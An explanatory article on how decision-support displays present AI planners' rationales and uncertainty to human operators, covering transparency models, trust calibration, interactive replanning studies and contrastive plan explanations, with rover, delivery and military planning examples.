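# Showing AI planner uncertainty and rationales to human operators in decision support

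## What an AI planner proposes and what its operator must judge

An AI planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions that meets given goals within given limits. *User Interfaces and Scheduling and Planning*, a summary of a 2017 workshop by Freedman, Chakraborti and colleagues, describes planning as one of the oldest research areas in artificial intelligence, with applications from supply chains to robots and space missions. In decision support, the planner's output goes to an operator, a trained person who revises, accepts or rejects the plan and is responsible for the result. Researchers study what the screen should show the operator besides the plan, above all the reasons for it and the chance that it will fail.

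### A rover's morning

A hypothetical rover has one morning's work to do. Its planner starts from an initial state in which the rover is at camp at 09:00 with 14 units of battery charge. The planner also needs a list of possible actions and the resources each one uses.

| Action | Time | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Drive between camp and the ridge, one way | 1 hour | 3 units |
| Photograph the ridge | 30 minutes | 1 unit |
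| Drill a sample at the ridge | 90 minutes | 4 units |
| Send data from camp | 30 minutes | 1 unit |

Sending data is a hard goal, one that every acceptable plan must achieve. The photograph and the sample are soft goals, which the mission team wants but may give up. The team prefers the sample. The plan must also meet constraints. A relay satellite passes overhead only between 13:00 and 14:00, and the battery must end the morning with at least 3 units.

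Doing everything would use 12 units and leave 2, one short of the 3-unit reserve. So the planner drops the photograph and returns a timetable: drive to the ridge at 09:00, drill at 10:00, drive back at 11:30, wait at camp from 12:30, and send data at 13:00. The rover finishes at 13:30 with 3 units left.

A classifier takes a case and returns one label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. The label is right or wrong, and often somebody later finds out which. The rover's plan, by contrast, is a chain of linked steps, so slow drilling delays the drive back and may make the rover miss the satellite pass. Another plan, which includes the photograph but no sample, also meets every constraint and leaves 6 units in the battery. The operator therefore has to judge whether the plan will work and whether another would be better, and may want to keep most of it while changing one step. Freedman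 and colleagues say an interface should let operators accept part of a plan without having to accept or reject all of it.

### Searching a model, or writing a plan

The older kind of planner searches an explicit model. Engineers write down what each action requires and what it changes, usually in a formal notation such as the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The program searches through possible sequences of actions, using heuristics (rules of thumb) to try the promising ones early, until it reaches a state that meets the goals. If the software is correct, any plan it returns is valid under the model. If an exhaustive search finds nothing, no valid plan exists. Explicit limits also make it possible to compute a reason. For example, if the photograph and the sample are both made hard goals, a new search fails as long as the battery reserve stays at 3 units.

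A large language model produces a plan as text, using patterns it learned in training. It accepts requests in ordinary language and can draw on general knowledge that engineers did not explicitly encode. On its own, it cannot guarantee that the plan's battery calculations are correct. The reasons it gives are also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the plan. Developers often combine the two approaches by having a language model draft the plan or translate the request and a simulator or plan checker test the result.

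An operator using a search planner mainly has to judge whether the planner's model matches the world. If the plan comes from a language model and hasn't been checked, the operator must also judge whether it follows from the facts in the request.

### Why a person still decides

Every model leaves out some facts. For example, the rover's drill may have overheated yesterday without anyone entering it. Freedman and colleagues report that companies deploying planners for clients regularly encounter such knowledge, which is hard to model or to fit into an existing solver.

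Preferences are also incomplete. The mission team prefers the sample to the photograph, but it might change its mind on seeing that the sample leaves no margin in the battery. People often work out what they want by looking at a plan they don't like, so planning in practice becomes a loop of proposal and revision. For the same reason, the workshop's speakers wanted planners to offer several plans, so that a user could trade efficiency against risk.

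Someone has to answer for a plan's outcome, and a 2025 US Air Force experiment, DASH-2, shows why that person can't approve an AI planner's proposals without checking them. Software teams built tools to propose ways of striking a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Some of the machine plans would not have worked. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude described the faults as subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather. The teams had only two weeks to write their software, and Claude expected later versions to do better, but he still wanted a human to check the plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future". The wrong sensor is hard to spot in a plan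 unless the display gives the operator something to check it against.

### What a display can add

A display can add a rationale, an uncertainty estimate, or both to a plan. A rationale gives the system's reasons for its plan or for not producing a different one. For the rover, it might read, "No photograph, because the battery would finish at 2 units and the reserve is 3." An uncertainty estimate might read, "30% chance of finishing below the reserve, because soft sand would raise the energy needed for each drive from 3 units to 4."

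The rationale shows the operator an input they may dispute, for example because they think 2 units is enough for one night. The estimate helps the operator choose between plans. Sand on even one leg would push the sampling plan below its reserve, whereas the photograph-only plan would have 4 units left even with sand both ways. The 30% figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that such plans fall short about 30% of the time. Neither the rationale nor the estimate accounts for the overheated drill, since the planner computes both from the same model. With the rationale, at least, an operator who knows about the drill may notice that its temperature is missing.

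Researchers commonly sort such information with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a 2014 report by Chen, Procci and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the model. "Agent" means any autonomous system, including a planner. SAT is based on the engineer Mica Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them together, and projecting what will happen next. For each of these, SAT defines a level of information that an interface can supply.

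| SAT level | What the operator sees | For the rover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | The timetable and the battery reading |
| 2 | The reasoning, and the constraints behind it | No photograph, because of the battery reserve |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, likelihood of success, and the uncertainty of those predictions | Finishes with 3 units; 30% chance of less |

The 2014 version includes uncertainty in level 3. Some later experiments separate it, comparing a display that gives only the predicted outcome with one that also shows how uncertain the prediction is. Display transparency then has four steps: the proposal alone, the reasons, the predicted outcome, and the uncertainty of that prediction.

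The levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed actions and the projected outcome, not the reasoning. They also expect each addition to add to the operator's work, because there is more to read, although a machine that calculates the chance of success spares the operator some mental arithmetic.

Good graphics can further reduce the operator's effort. One design, by Kilgore and Voshell, shows several unmanned vehicles as icons on a map. Icons are larger for vehicles that could reach the target sooner, and their opacity shows how well each vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can then see at a glance why the planner passed over the nearest vehicle, and so gets level 2 information without reading any text.

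### Trust, reliance and their failures

Whether showing a planner's uncertainty and rationale helps depends on what the operator does with its proposal. In a 2004 review that most of this literature follows, John Lee and Katrina See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They treat reliance as behaviour, meaning the use of what the system offers. An operator may rely on a planner they distrust, accepting its plan because there is no time to make another.

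Operators can rely on a planner wrongly in two ways, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called misuse and disuse in earlier work. Misuse means relying on the planner when it is wrong, either by missing a problem it did not flag or by following it despite signs of error. Disuse means neglecting a planner that is right, often after a history of false alarms. Lee and See add the corresponding attitudes of overtrust and distrust, and between them calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual reliability. Chen and colleagues lay out the possible cases.

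| The proposal is | The operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Proper use |
| Correct | Overrides it or alters it for the worse | Disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it and puts it right | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides it with another mistake | Error |

The last row matters more for planners than for classifiers. An operator who rejects a wrong yes-or-no label knows the other label is right, but one who rejects a faulty plan still has to find a sound plan, and may fail.

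The table also shows why a display that raises trust may do harm. Suppose a planner makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are correct. With the old display, operators accept 70% of the correct proposals and 30% of the wrong ones. With a new display that gives fluent reasons, they accept 90% and 80%. Operators now accept 16 more good plans and 10 more bad ones. The new display is worse overall if carrying out a bad plan does more than 1.6 times as much harm as refusing a good one, and in aviation or military work the ratio can be far higher. Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, has fallen from 40 percentage points to 10, though operators' scores on a trust questionnaire might well have risen.

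Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency". If a display reveals that a planner is unreliable, trust ought to fall. They argue that transparency should lead to calibrated trust, which should lead to better decisions about when to use the system and so improve performance. In 2014 this was a proposal with some supporting studies, and experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles have since tested it.

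### Use in 2026

The US armed forces are now trying out several planners, and the best-known project is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 with a prototype contract for Scale AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would also use software from Anduril and Microsoft. It serves planning staffs at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes three layers: an interface where planners type requests in ordinary language, AI agents that run simulations and summarise the results, and the simulation models. Both commands were still testing Thunderforge in January 2026.

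The figure most often attached to the project, a 36% gain in speed, comes from advertising. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an eBook, promises a 36% cut in "strategic and operational planning time" but gives no method. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news item relaying Breaking Defense, reports a narrower finding by an unnamed "leading defense research organization" that teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is one step in a seven-step process. If it took a quarter of the total time, cutting it by 36% would shorten the whole process by 9%. The item does not give the number of teams or explain how their work was scored, so the claim about quality is hard to assess.

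Official statements do not supply the missing evidence. Admiral Samuel Paparo (2026), who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, lists several AI tools in *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, a written statement to the Senate. The list does not include Thunderforge, and the statement gives no measurements of speed or quality for the tools it does include. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental planner meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but gives no results showing that it does. Scale AI itself concedes in a paper on wargaming that pilot projects in that field have yielded "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or purchasing.

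The Air Force's next experiment, DASH-3, measured speed and quality separately. Tools from six companies and military personnel from three countries worked on the same kinds of problems, including rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the tools were up to 90% faster, and evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the human plans.

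That is a large gap, though the conditions favoured the machines. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' training, gave the participants about 20 pages of new material to absorb beforehand, and put them under time pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of that material for its software. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The published scores compare tools with people, but there are none for operators who had to pick out a tool's unworkable plans.

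## How operators revise constraints and ask for a new plan

In the first year of NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission, geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to decide what a rover should do the next day. They wanted it to do more than its time, energy and data storage allowed. In *Planning as an Iterative Process*, Smith (2012) used these meetings to argue that automated planners enter the process too late. Specialists used software to help build a detailed plan only after the scientists had settled their goals by discussion.

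Smith argued that the scientists did not know what was achievable, or what they would give up for one more measurement, until they had seen some options. A planner running during the meeting could show them an example plan. They would then criticise parts of it, for example by asking to keep three activities but do the first before 4pm, and the planner would look for a new plan that met the request. Smith expected this to work better than questioning the scientists about their preferences, which would annoy them and miss preferences they did not know they had. He also wanted the planner to return several quite different plans early in the process.

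### One round of the loop

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, write one round of this process as a triple:

δ = ⟨G_ref, G_enf, π⟩

G_ref is the set of reference goals, which are all the goals the operator would like to achieve. G_enf is the set of enforced goals, the part of G_ref that the next plan must achieve. It contains the soft goals that the operator has made hard for one round and any goals that are always hard. The sample plan π achieves every goal in G_enf and is usually one of many plans that do. If no such plan exists, π is empty. The operator looks at the result, chooses new reference and enforced goals, and starts the next round.

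Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a web tool for this loop and tried it on a small delivery task. A red and a blue truck have three units of fuel each, and every stretch of road uses one unit. There are five packages, numbered 0 to 4. The operator chooses from 11 goals. Six are deliveries, including two alternative destinations for package 4. The other five concern how the trucks make the deliveries, such as carrying packages 2 and 3 on the same truck. Package 0 has priority, so the plan must deliver it in every round.

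Eifler and Hoffmann list the impossible combinations of goals, so a reader can work out what an operator would see over four rounds.

| Round | Enforced goals besides package 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Package 1 to the green house, package 4 to the packing station | No plan exists |
| 2 | Package 1 to the green house, package 4 to the post office | A plan |
| 3 | The same, plus delivery of packages 2 and 3 | A plan that delivers all five packages |
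| 4 | The same, plus one truck for packages 2 and 3 | No plan exists |

After round 4 the operator has to drop a goal. Dropping the new request or the delivery of package 1 or package 3 would make a plan possible, but dropping the delivery of package 2 would not, which is hard to guess. The operator can find this out by trial and error, or the planner can compute the minimal conflict sets, the smallest groups of goals that cannot all be met. Almost all of the six planning researchers who tested the tool began with a selection of goals that had no plan, and most complained that they could not ask why.

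When a plan exists, the tool shows an animation of it and lists the enforced goals, the other goals the plan happens to achieve, and the goals it misses. An operator who wants to keep one of these other achieved goals should enforce it, since the next plan may not achieve it.

A planner of this kind checks its goals only in the final state, so a rule about how the trucks behave must be expressed as a condition on that state. For example, to keep the red truck off a certain road, the software can add the fact "the red truck has not used this road" to the model. The fact starts out true, becomes false if the truck drives there, and must still be true at the end. Users of the full tool can add such rules by writing a logical formula or filling in a template that an expert has prepared. They cannot change the starting state or the definitions of the actions, so an operator who learns that a truck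 has less fuel than the model assumes cannot enter that information.

### Changing what the planner optimises

Many planners score each plan with an objective function, a weighted sum of things such as area searched and fuel saved, and return the plan with the best score. The operator can steer the planner by changing the weights. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) tested this with 30 students and researchers. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and, when orders allowed, destroyed hostile ones.

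The planner could weigh five quantities: area covered, search tasks set by the operator, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets, and fuel efficiency. One group had a fixed objective, another used radio buttons to select one quantity at a time, and a third used checkboxes to select any combination. A selected quantity had a weight of 1, and an unselected one had a weight of 0.05, or zero for destroying hostile targets. The researchers chose on-off switches because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. Everyone ran two 20-minute missions, with orders changing every five minutes in one of them.

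The groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed. Both groups with adjustable objectives showed better situation awareness than the fixed group, updating an unknown target's label more accurately when messages revealed whether it was hostile or friendly (p = 0.003 for checkboxes, p = 0.019 for radio buttons). Checkbox users also rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups did, although all three groups were about equally satisfied with the plans.

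The lack of a performance gain is a little surprising, since the fixed group's planner could not follow the changing orders. Those operators may have made up for it by creating search tasks by hand. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Radio-button users changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for checkbox users. Concentrating on one quantity helped when the orders named one priority. In the mission with changing orders, radio-button users found the most targets in the opening minutes, when searching came first. But three of them destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues think the frequent switching made mistakes more likely, though they say poor training or inexperience could also be the cause.

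They also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which the six participants gave their highest rating to the interface with the most control over the weights. But the best plans, judged by mission time and target value, came from an interface with no such control. The participants had also been considering risk and distance, which the score left out. So a plan may be closer to what the operator wanted even when a fixed scoring formula counts it as a failure.

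### Editing the plan

An operator can also change the plan itself. The rover mission's specialists did this with MAPGEN, a program that let them place activities on a timeline. MAPGEN filled in the details and flagged any constraint their changes broke.

The Deck operations Course of Action Planner (DCAP), a prototype for aircraft carriers, lets operators adjust the planner's objectives and edit its plans. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes its design for handling problems such as a catapult failure or a fuel leak. The operator first drags four groups (airborne aircraft, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles) onto a five-level ladder of importance, and their positions set the weights in the objective function. Ryan and colleagues chose a ladder because people judge relative importance better than absolute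 values. The operator can then mark individual aircraft as priorities and drag their timelines to suggest earlier or later tasks.

The planner treats fuel limits and the order of tasks as hard constraints. It treats the operator's suggestions as soft constraints and follows them as closely as it can. It then shows each aircraft's proposed timeline directly below the current one, and a diamond-shaped chart shows which of the four groups would gain or lose. Nothing changes until the operator accepts the new schedule. In the 2011 version, the display did not flag suggestions the planner had failed to meet, although the designers were working on this.

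Ryan and colleagues had not yet run a usability study, but they compared DCAP in simulation with manual replanning based on rules of thumb from Navy personnel, running each method 30 times per scenario. When a catapult failed during a launch, manual replanning gave shorter missions and fewer cases of vehicles coming too close together. DCAP did better on both measures when two damaged aircraft had to land. It did poorly in the launch scenario because its model wrongly treated a catapult as permanently out of action whenever a crew member stepped inside the warning boundary. Operators cannot use the ladder or the timelines to tell the planner that the person will soon move.

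In DCAP, the planner writes the schedule and the operator adjusts it. In RADAR, a prototype for fire chiefs, the chief writes the plan and, after listing some actions, can ask the planner for the rest (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020). The planner keeps the chief's actions in their original order and searches for others to add before, between or after them until the plan reaches the goal. The chief can undo the additions.

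Fire chiefs are hard to recruit, so the researchers tested these functions in iPass, a similar system that students use to plan their degrees. They ran an ablation study, which removes features to see what each contributes. They divided the 56 students into four groups: one could ask what was wrong with a plan, one could ask for suggestions, one could do both, and one could do neither. Every group could check whether a finished plan was valid. Each student made two plans and had 20 minutes for each.

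Only the students with both aids were significantly faster than those with neither (p < 0.05 for the first plan and p < 0.01 for the second). Students who could ask for suggestions did so about four times and then deleted many of the suggested actions, probably because the planner did not know their preferences. Even so, half of them were happy with their final plan, a larger share than in the group without aids. The study did not score the plans, so it cannot show whether the aids improved them.

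When a planner is based on a language model, the operator can also describe changes to the plan in words. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of revising such a plan.

| The operator | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|
| Comments on the whole plan | The model writes a new version of all of it |
| Selects some steps and comments on them | The model rewrites those steps, and the software fits them back into the unchanged rest |
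| Edits a step directly | The software makes exactly that change, without using the model |

When an operator comments on the whole plan, the model can change steps the operator was happy with. Commenting on selected steps avoids this, but the model then receives only those steps and the inputs and outputs that connect them to the rest, so it may miss problems elsewhere in the plan.

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) let people revise a robot arm's plan in words or by direct editing, then watch it in a physics simulation before the real robot moved. The 35 participants reported more control and a clearer view of the robot's plan than with a version that hid the plan's steps. Such tools can take longer to use. *Waypoint* (2026) compares a plan viewer, where people comment on and edit a coding agent's plan, with the agent's ordinary planning mode. Across 32 sessions, review and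 revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with the viewer and 8.2 without it. Participants asked for 21 revisions in each condition, so the extra time did not come from more rounds of revision. However, they made 83 comments, questions and other interventions with the viewer, compared with 54 without it.

### Telling the planner what the operator is unsure of

Sometimes the operator knows more than the planner but is not certain. For example, a rescuer may think that a victim is probably in the stairwell and possibly in the kitchen. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2025) compares three ways of entering such beliefs on a map. In the precision interface, the user sets the probability of each place with a slider. In the paint interface, the user paints a heat map that is brighter where an object is more likely to be. In the rank interface,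 the user only lists places in order of likelihood.

The 28 participants, all from the US Naval Research Laboratory, used each interface to tell a robot where it might find an umbrella and a bag. The researchers then ran simulations in which the robot planned as if each object were in its most likely place. If the object wasn't there, the robot made a new plan using the next most likely place.

| Average result | Precision | Paint | Rank |
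|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| Seconds to enter the beliefs | 151.5 | 140.7 | 108.8 |
| Errors in the order of places | 1.06 | 2.74 | 1.23 |
| Steps the simulated robot needed | 32.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |

The ranking interface was significantly easier and faster to use than the precision interface. The painting interface produced the most errors in the order of places, but the robot needed no more steps with it than with precision. Porfirio and colleagues suspect that a smeared patch of paint makes the robot search the surrounding area, which makes up for small mistakes. Searches were longest with ranking, but no difference in steps between any two interfaces was statistically significant.

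Participants only had to enter probabilities that the experiment supplied, so the results show how well each interface records a belief. Real operators would also have to judge how likely each place is, and they may judge badly.

### Where the loop breaks

The loop depends on quick answers. In Forest's experiment each search took 20 to 30 seconds, so ten rounds would mean up to five minutes of waiting. Grover and colleagues report that finding the best plan takes too long in complex domains, and that computing the shortest complete explanations took too long even for degree plans. Eifler and Hoffmann avoided the delay in their user study by computing all the conflicts in advance. This required a fixed list of goals, so participants could not add a new goal after seeing a plan, which is part of what Smith wanted from the process.

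Other requests fail because the interface has no way to express them. Smith gives the example of a rule against doing both of two activities unless energy is left over after the main goals. Smith found such rules awkward to write in PDDL 3.0, a version of the standard planning language that includes preferences, and doubted that existing planners could handle them efficiently. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment, four of the ten radio-button users complained in writing that they could choose only one priority. Checkboxes did not fully solve the problem. One user wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

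Operators may also explore very little. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, Cummings, Marquez and Roy asked 34 people, mainly graduate students, to plan walking routes for astronauts on the Moon. In different trials, participants had to minimise distance, walking time, the astronaut's energy use, or energy use combined with poor lighting. They placed waypoints on a map, and the software scored the route on that measure. They then moved, added or deleted waypoints to improve the score, with a penalty for taking more than four minutes. In two further trials the software's calculations were faulty, and participants knew it.

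About three-quarters of the participants only adjusted their first route, while the rest built new ones to compare. Neither strategy produced significantly cheaper routes. Participants created the first route themselves, so the result is weak evidence about operators who stay close to a planner's proposal, which is more dangerous if the proposal is wrong.

Walking time was unexpectedly the hardest quantity to minimise. Final routes averaged 26% above the best possible value for time, compared with 3% for distance and 6.5% for energy and lighting combined. Time depended strongly on slope, so moving a waypoint slightly could change it a great deal. In one example, a small adjustment changed the time by 26%, while a larger adjustment to the same route changed another measure by only 2.6%. The researchers think these large swings on the display made it harder for people to settle on a good route.

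Revision usually helped when the calculations were accurate, and only 2% of final routes were worse than the first attempt. With faulty calculations, 18% of participants made their route worse when minimising time, by an average of 17%, and 35% did so when minimising energy and lighting costs, by an average of 3%. Cummings and colleagues found that participants given the faulty time calculations generally could not tell when they had reached the fastest route and kept editing past it.

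## Answering "why this plan and not another?"

Most of the researchers who tried Eifler and Hoffmann's delivery tool complained that they could not ask why a request had failed. Operators also want reasons when the planner succeeds but returns a plan they did not expect. Their question is usually contrastive, meaning "why this rather than that?", even if they leave out the second half. Philosophers call the alternative the foil. When asked why he robbed banks, the bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly replied that that's where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he robbed anything at all. A planner's answer can likewise fail to address the operator's question if it assumes the wrong foil.

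### From a question to a second plan

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) answer a contrastive question by making a second plan. Their software turns the foil into a constraint, adds it to the model and runs the same planner again. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model. The operator sees both plans side by side with their costs, and colours mark the actions the new plan adds, drops or reschedules. The operator can accept either plan or ask another question, as in the planning loop described earlier.

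Suppose a planner has two trucks and several packages to deliver. It returns a 10-hour plan in which truck A carries package 2. The operator asks why truck B does not carry it. The software adds the constraint that truck B must load package 2, and the planner returns a 13-hour plan. The answer is that using truck B for package 2 would add 3 hours.

A constraint can rule plans out but cannot make new ones possible. If Π is the original problem, φ the constraint and C* the duration of the best possible plan, then

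C*(Π with φ) ≥ C*(Π)

If the constrained plan takes 9 hours instead of 13, the planner missed a better plan than its original 10-hour one, because the constrained plan is also valid for the original problem. A planner that does not always find the best plan may also return a 13-hour plan when there is an 11-hour plan that uses truck B. The 13-hour result therefore tells the operator only that using truck B need not add more than 3 hours to the plan on the screen.

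Planners sometimes miss better plans. Krarup and colleagues randomly generated 840 questions about 12 standard test problems, which involved stacking crates, running lifts and scheduling astronauts' work. Many of the constraints derived from these questions led to better plans for the harder problems, although the questions did not target any weakness in the original plan. The largest improvement shortened a crate-stacking plan from about 256 time units to 171.

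The median delay in finding a first plan was under 4 seconds for every test problem. But the planner found no plan for 86 of the 840 constrained problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for most of them. In those cases, an operator cannot tell whether the alternative is impossible or just hard to plan.

### What people ask

To learn which questions the software should handle, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people from outside the planning field. Participants watched animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river by boat, trucks and aircraft delivered six packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They wrote down every question they had, 168 in all. The researchers sorted 151 of these (90%) into seven contrastive types and worked out a constraint for each type.

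| Question | Constraint on the second plan | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include action A? | A must not occur | 75 |
| Why does it use A at this point rather than B? | B replaces A, and everything before that point stays the same | 35 |
| Why does it not include A? | A must occur | 17 |
| Why does A come before B? | A may occur only after B | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside this time window? | A may occur only inside the window | 6 |
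| Why does A happen now, rather than earlier or later? | A must occur earlier or later by at least the stated amount | 6 |
| Why does A not happen in this time window? | A must occur inside the window, and may also occur outside it | 2 |

The other 17 were "how" and "what" questions or had nothing to do with the plan, such as why a square in the animation changed colour.

The 90% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. They treated a plain "why did it do A?" as contrastive, with "not doing A" as the implied alternative, and this was the most common type. Participants named a different action they had expected only in the 35 questions of the second type. For two of the three plans, the researchers also told participants to ask only about the plan's actions and decisions. But when participants could ask anything, 65 of 67 questions still began with "why".

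They had also received a detailed description of each task. People who are still learning what a model contains may ask different questions. Krarup and colleagues report that users of an automated drilling system first asked mainly about the model as a whole, then asked about particular actions once they trusted it.

As with the rule about the red truck's road, the software makes an action compulsory by adding a fact, such as "truck B has loaded package 2", that the action makes true and that must be true at the end. For a time window, it adds a permission that holds only during the window. The operator picks a question type from a menu and fills in the actions, because turning ordinary language into a constraint is a separate problem. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the framework to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a tank that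 fills while a valve is open.

### Why a list of differences may not be a reason

In the researchers' warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry deliver two pallets in 20 minutes. Tom's last action is to drive to a shelf where it has nothing to do. If the operator asks why, the software makes a new plan without that drive. The new plan takes 23.5 minutes and has Tom deliver one of the pallets. The display shows the changed actions and the extra 3.5 minutes, but it does not explain that Tom drives away to clear the shelf where Jerry has to unload. It also highlights any differences between the plans that are unrelated to the question.

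Sometimes the second plan does not test the operator's idea. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an earlier version of the warehouse, in which the operator asks why Tom leaves a pallet behind instead of picking it up. The constraint forces Tom to load the pallet. In the new plan, Tom loads it, puts it straight down again and carries on as before, which adds 3.5 minutes. The plan does not show what would happen if Tom delivered the pallet, which is what the operator wanted to know.

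Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter constraint, under which the requested action must contribute to a goal. They tested it with a request that Tom prepare an extra shelf. The planner met the constraint by having Tom put a pallet on that shelf, pick it up again and then deliver it. They concluded that ruling out all such detours would probably need a long additional search.

They also had 20 volunteers use the software to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw only the two plans side by side. The median response to statements that the explanations were satisfying was "somewhat agree" with highlighting and "neutral" without it. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, overstates the certainty. It is too small for a comparison of 20 people and suggests a test that counted every rating as a separate observation. The study did not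 test whether participants understood the plan correctly. In written comments, participants who had the highlighting asked for more than a comparison. One wanted an explanation "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

A larger survey also found that people like to have a reason. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 online participants to rate descriptions of a robot's route. Participants reported better understanding and more trust that the information was correct when "because it leads to the shortest route" was added to a bare statement of the robot's move. Describing only the moves that mattered most lowered both ratings, though participants spent less time on the questions. All the routes were optimal, so the survey did not test whether a reason would also raise trust in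 a bad route.

### Finding the detail responsible for the gap

Telling an operator that the plan changed because they asked for truck B does not explain why truck B takes 3 hours longer. *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking for the cause by abstraction, which means removing details from the model so that it still allows every earlier plan and possibly more. The software removes the same detail from the original problem and from the version that requires truck B, then solves both again. If the two new plans are equally good, that detail was a cause of the gap.

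Suppose truck B is too heavy for a bridge and has to take a longer road. When the software removes the weight limit, the plan with truck B also takes 10 hours. The software can then show the operator that using truck B would take 3 hours longer because the truck is too heavy for the bridge.

Other deletions can close the gap without giving a useful reason, so later work by the same group scores each candidate on two measures:

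convergence = 1 − (gap after the deletion ÷ gap before it)

perturbation = change in the original plan's cost ÷ the original plan's cost

For the trucks, suppose that 1 hour of each plan is loading and the rest is driving.

| Detail removed | Hours, original problem | Hours, truck B required | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | – | – |
| The bridge's weight limit | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
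| One hour of the longer road | 10 | 12 | 0.33 | 0 |
| All driving time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The weight limit is the best candidate because deleting it closes the whole gap without changing the original plan's duration. Deleting all driving time also closes the gap, but only by turning the delivery problem into a loading problem. In a realistic model, many details may score as well as the weight limit, and the software has to solve both problems again for each detail it tries.

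Abstraction can also help when no plan with truck B exists. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes a method that simplifies the model until a plan exists, then looks for a milestone that every such plan must reach but that cannot be reached in the fuller model. Another possible answer is a list of the conflicting goals, which the next section covers.

### How people explain the same gaps

If people explain these gaps in some other way, abstraction may produce reasons that operators find unnatural. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 20 people to write their own explanations. The participants worked on four problems: delivering meat and cereals, photographing planets and stars from a satellite, building houses, and collecting data with a rover. For each problem, they saw the best plan and then explained why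 each of two added constraints made the plan slower (five of the eight constraints) or the problem impossible (the other three).

The researchers compared the 160 explanations with the planning models and found that 151 (94%) mentioned a detail that could be removed by abstraction. They classed 123 explanations as causal and 37 as merely descriptive. In the satellite problem, for example, a participant gave a cause by pointing out that the task required a visible-light image, which one instrument could not take. Another participant wrote, "Because more steps are involved as two instruments are being used", which describes the slower plan but doesn't explain why it needs both instruments.

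The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks because it includes descriptive explanations. For example, an explanation that the rover drives further counted as removing driving time. The researchers also tested actually removing the details, and those results are more informative. Participants had cited 265 details in total, counting repeats.

| Effect of removing the detail | Number | Share |
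|---|---|---|
| Closes the gap and leaves the original plan's cost unchanged | 127 | 48% |
| Closes the gap but changes the original plan's cost | 32 | 12% |
| Closes part of the gap | 58 | 22% |
| Has no effect on the gap | 48 | 18% |

So people often cited the kind of detail that scores best on the two measures, but they were often wrong. Many said the slower plan took longer because the satellite needed time to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but it could do this while performing other actions. A computed reason would avoid that mistake if the model was correct.

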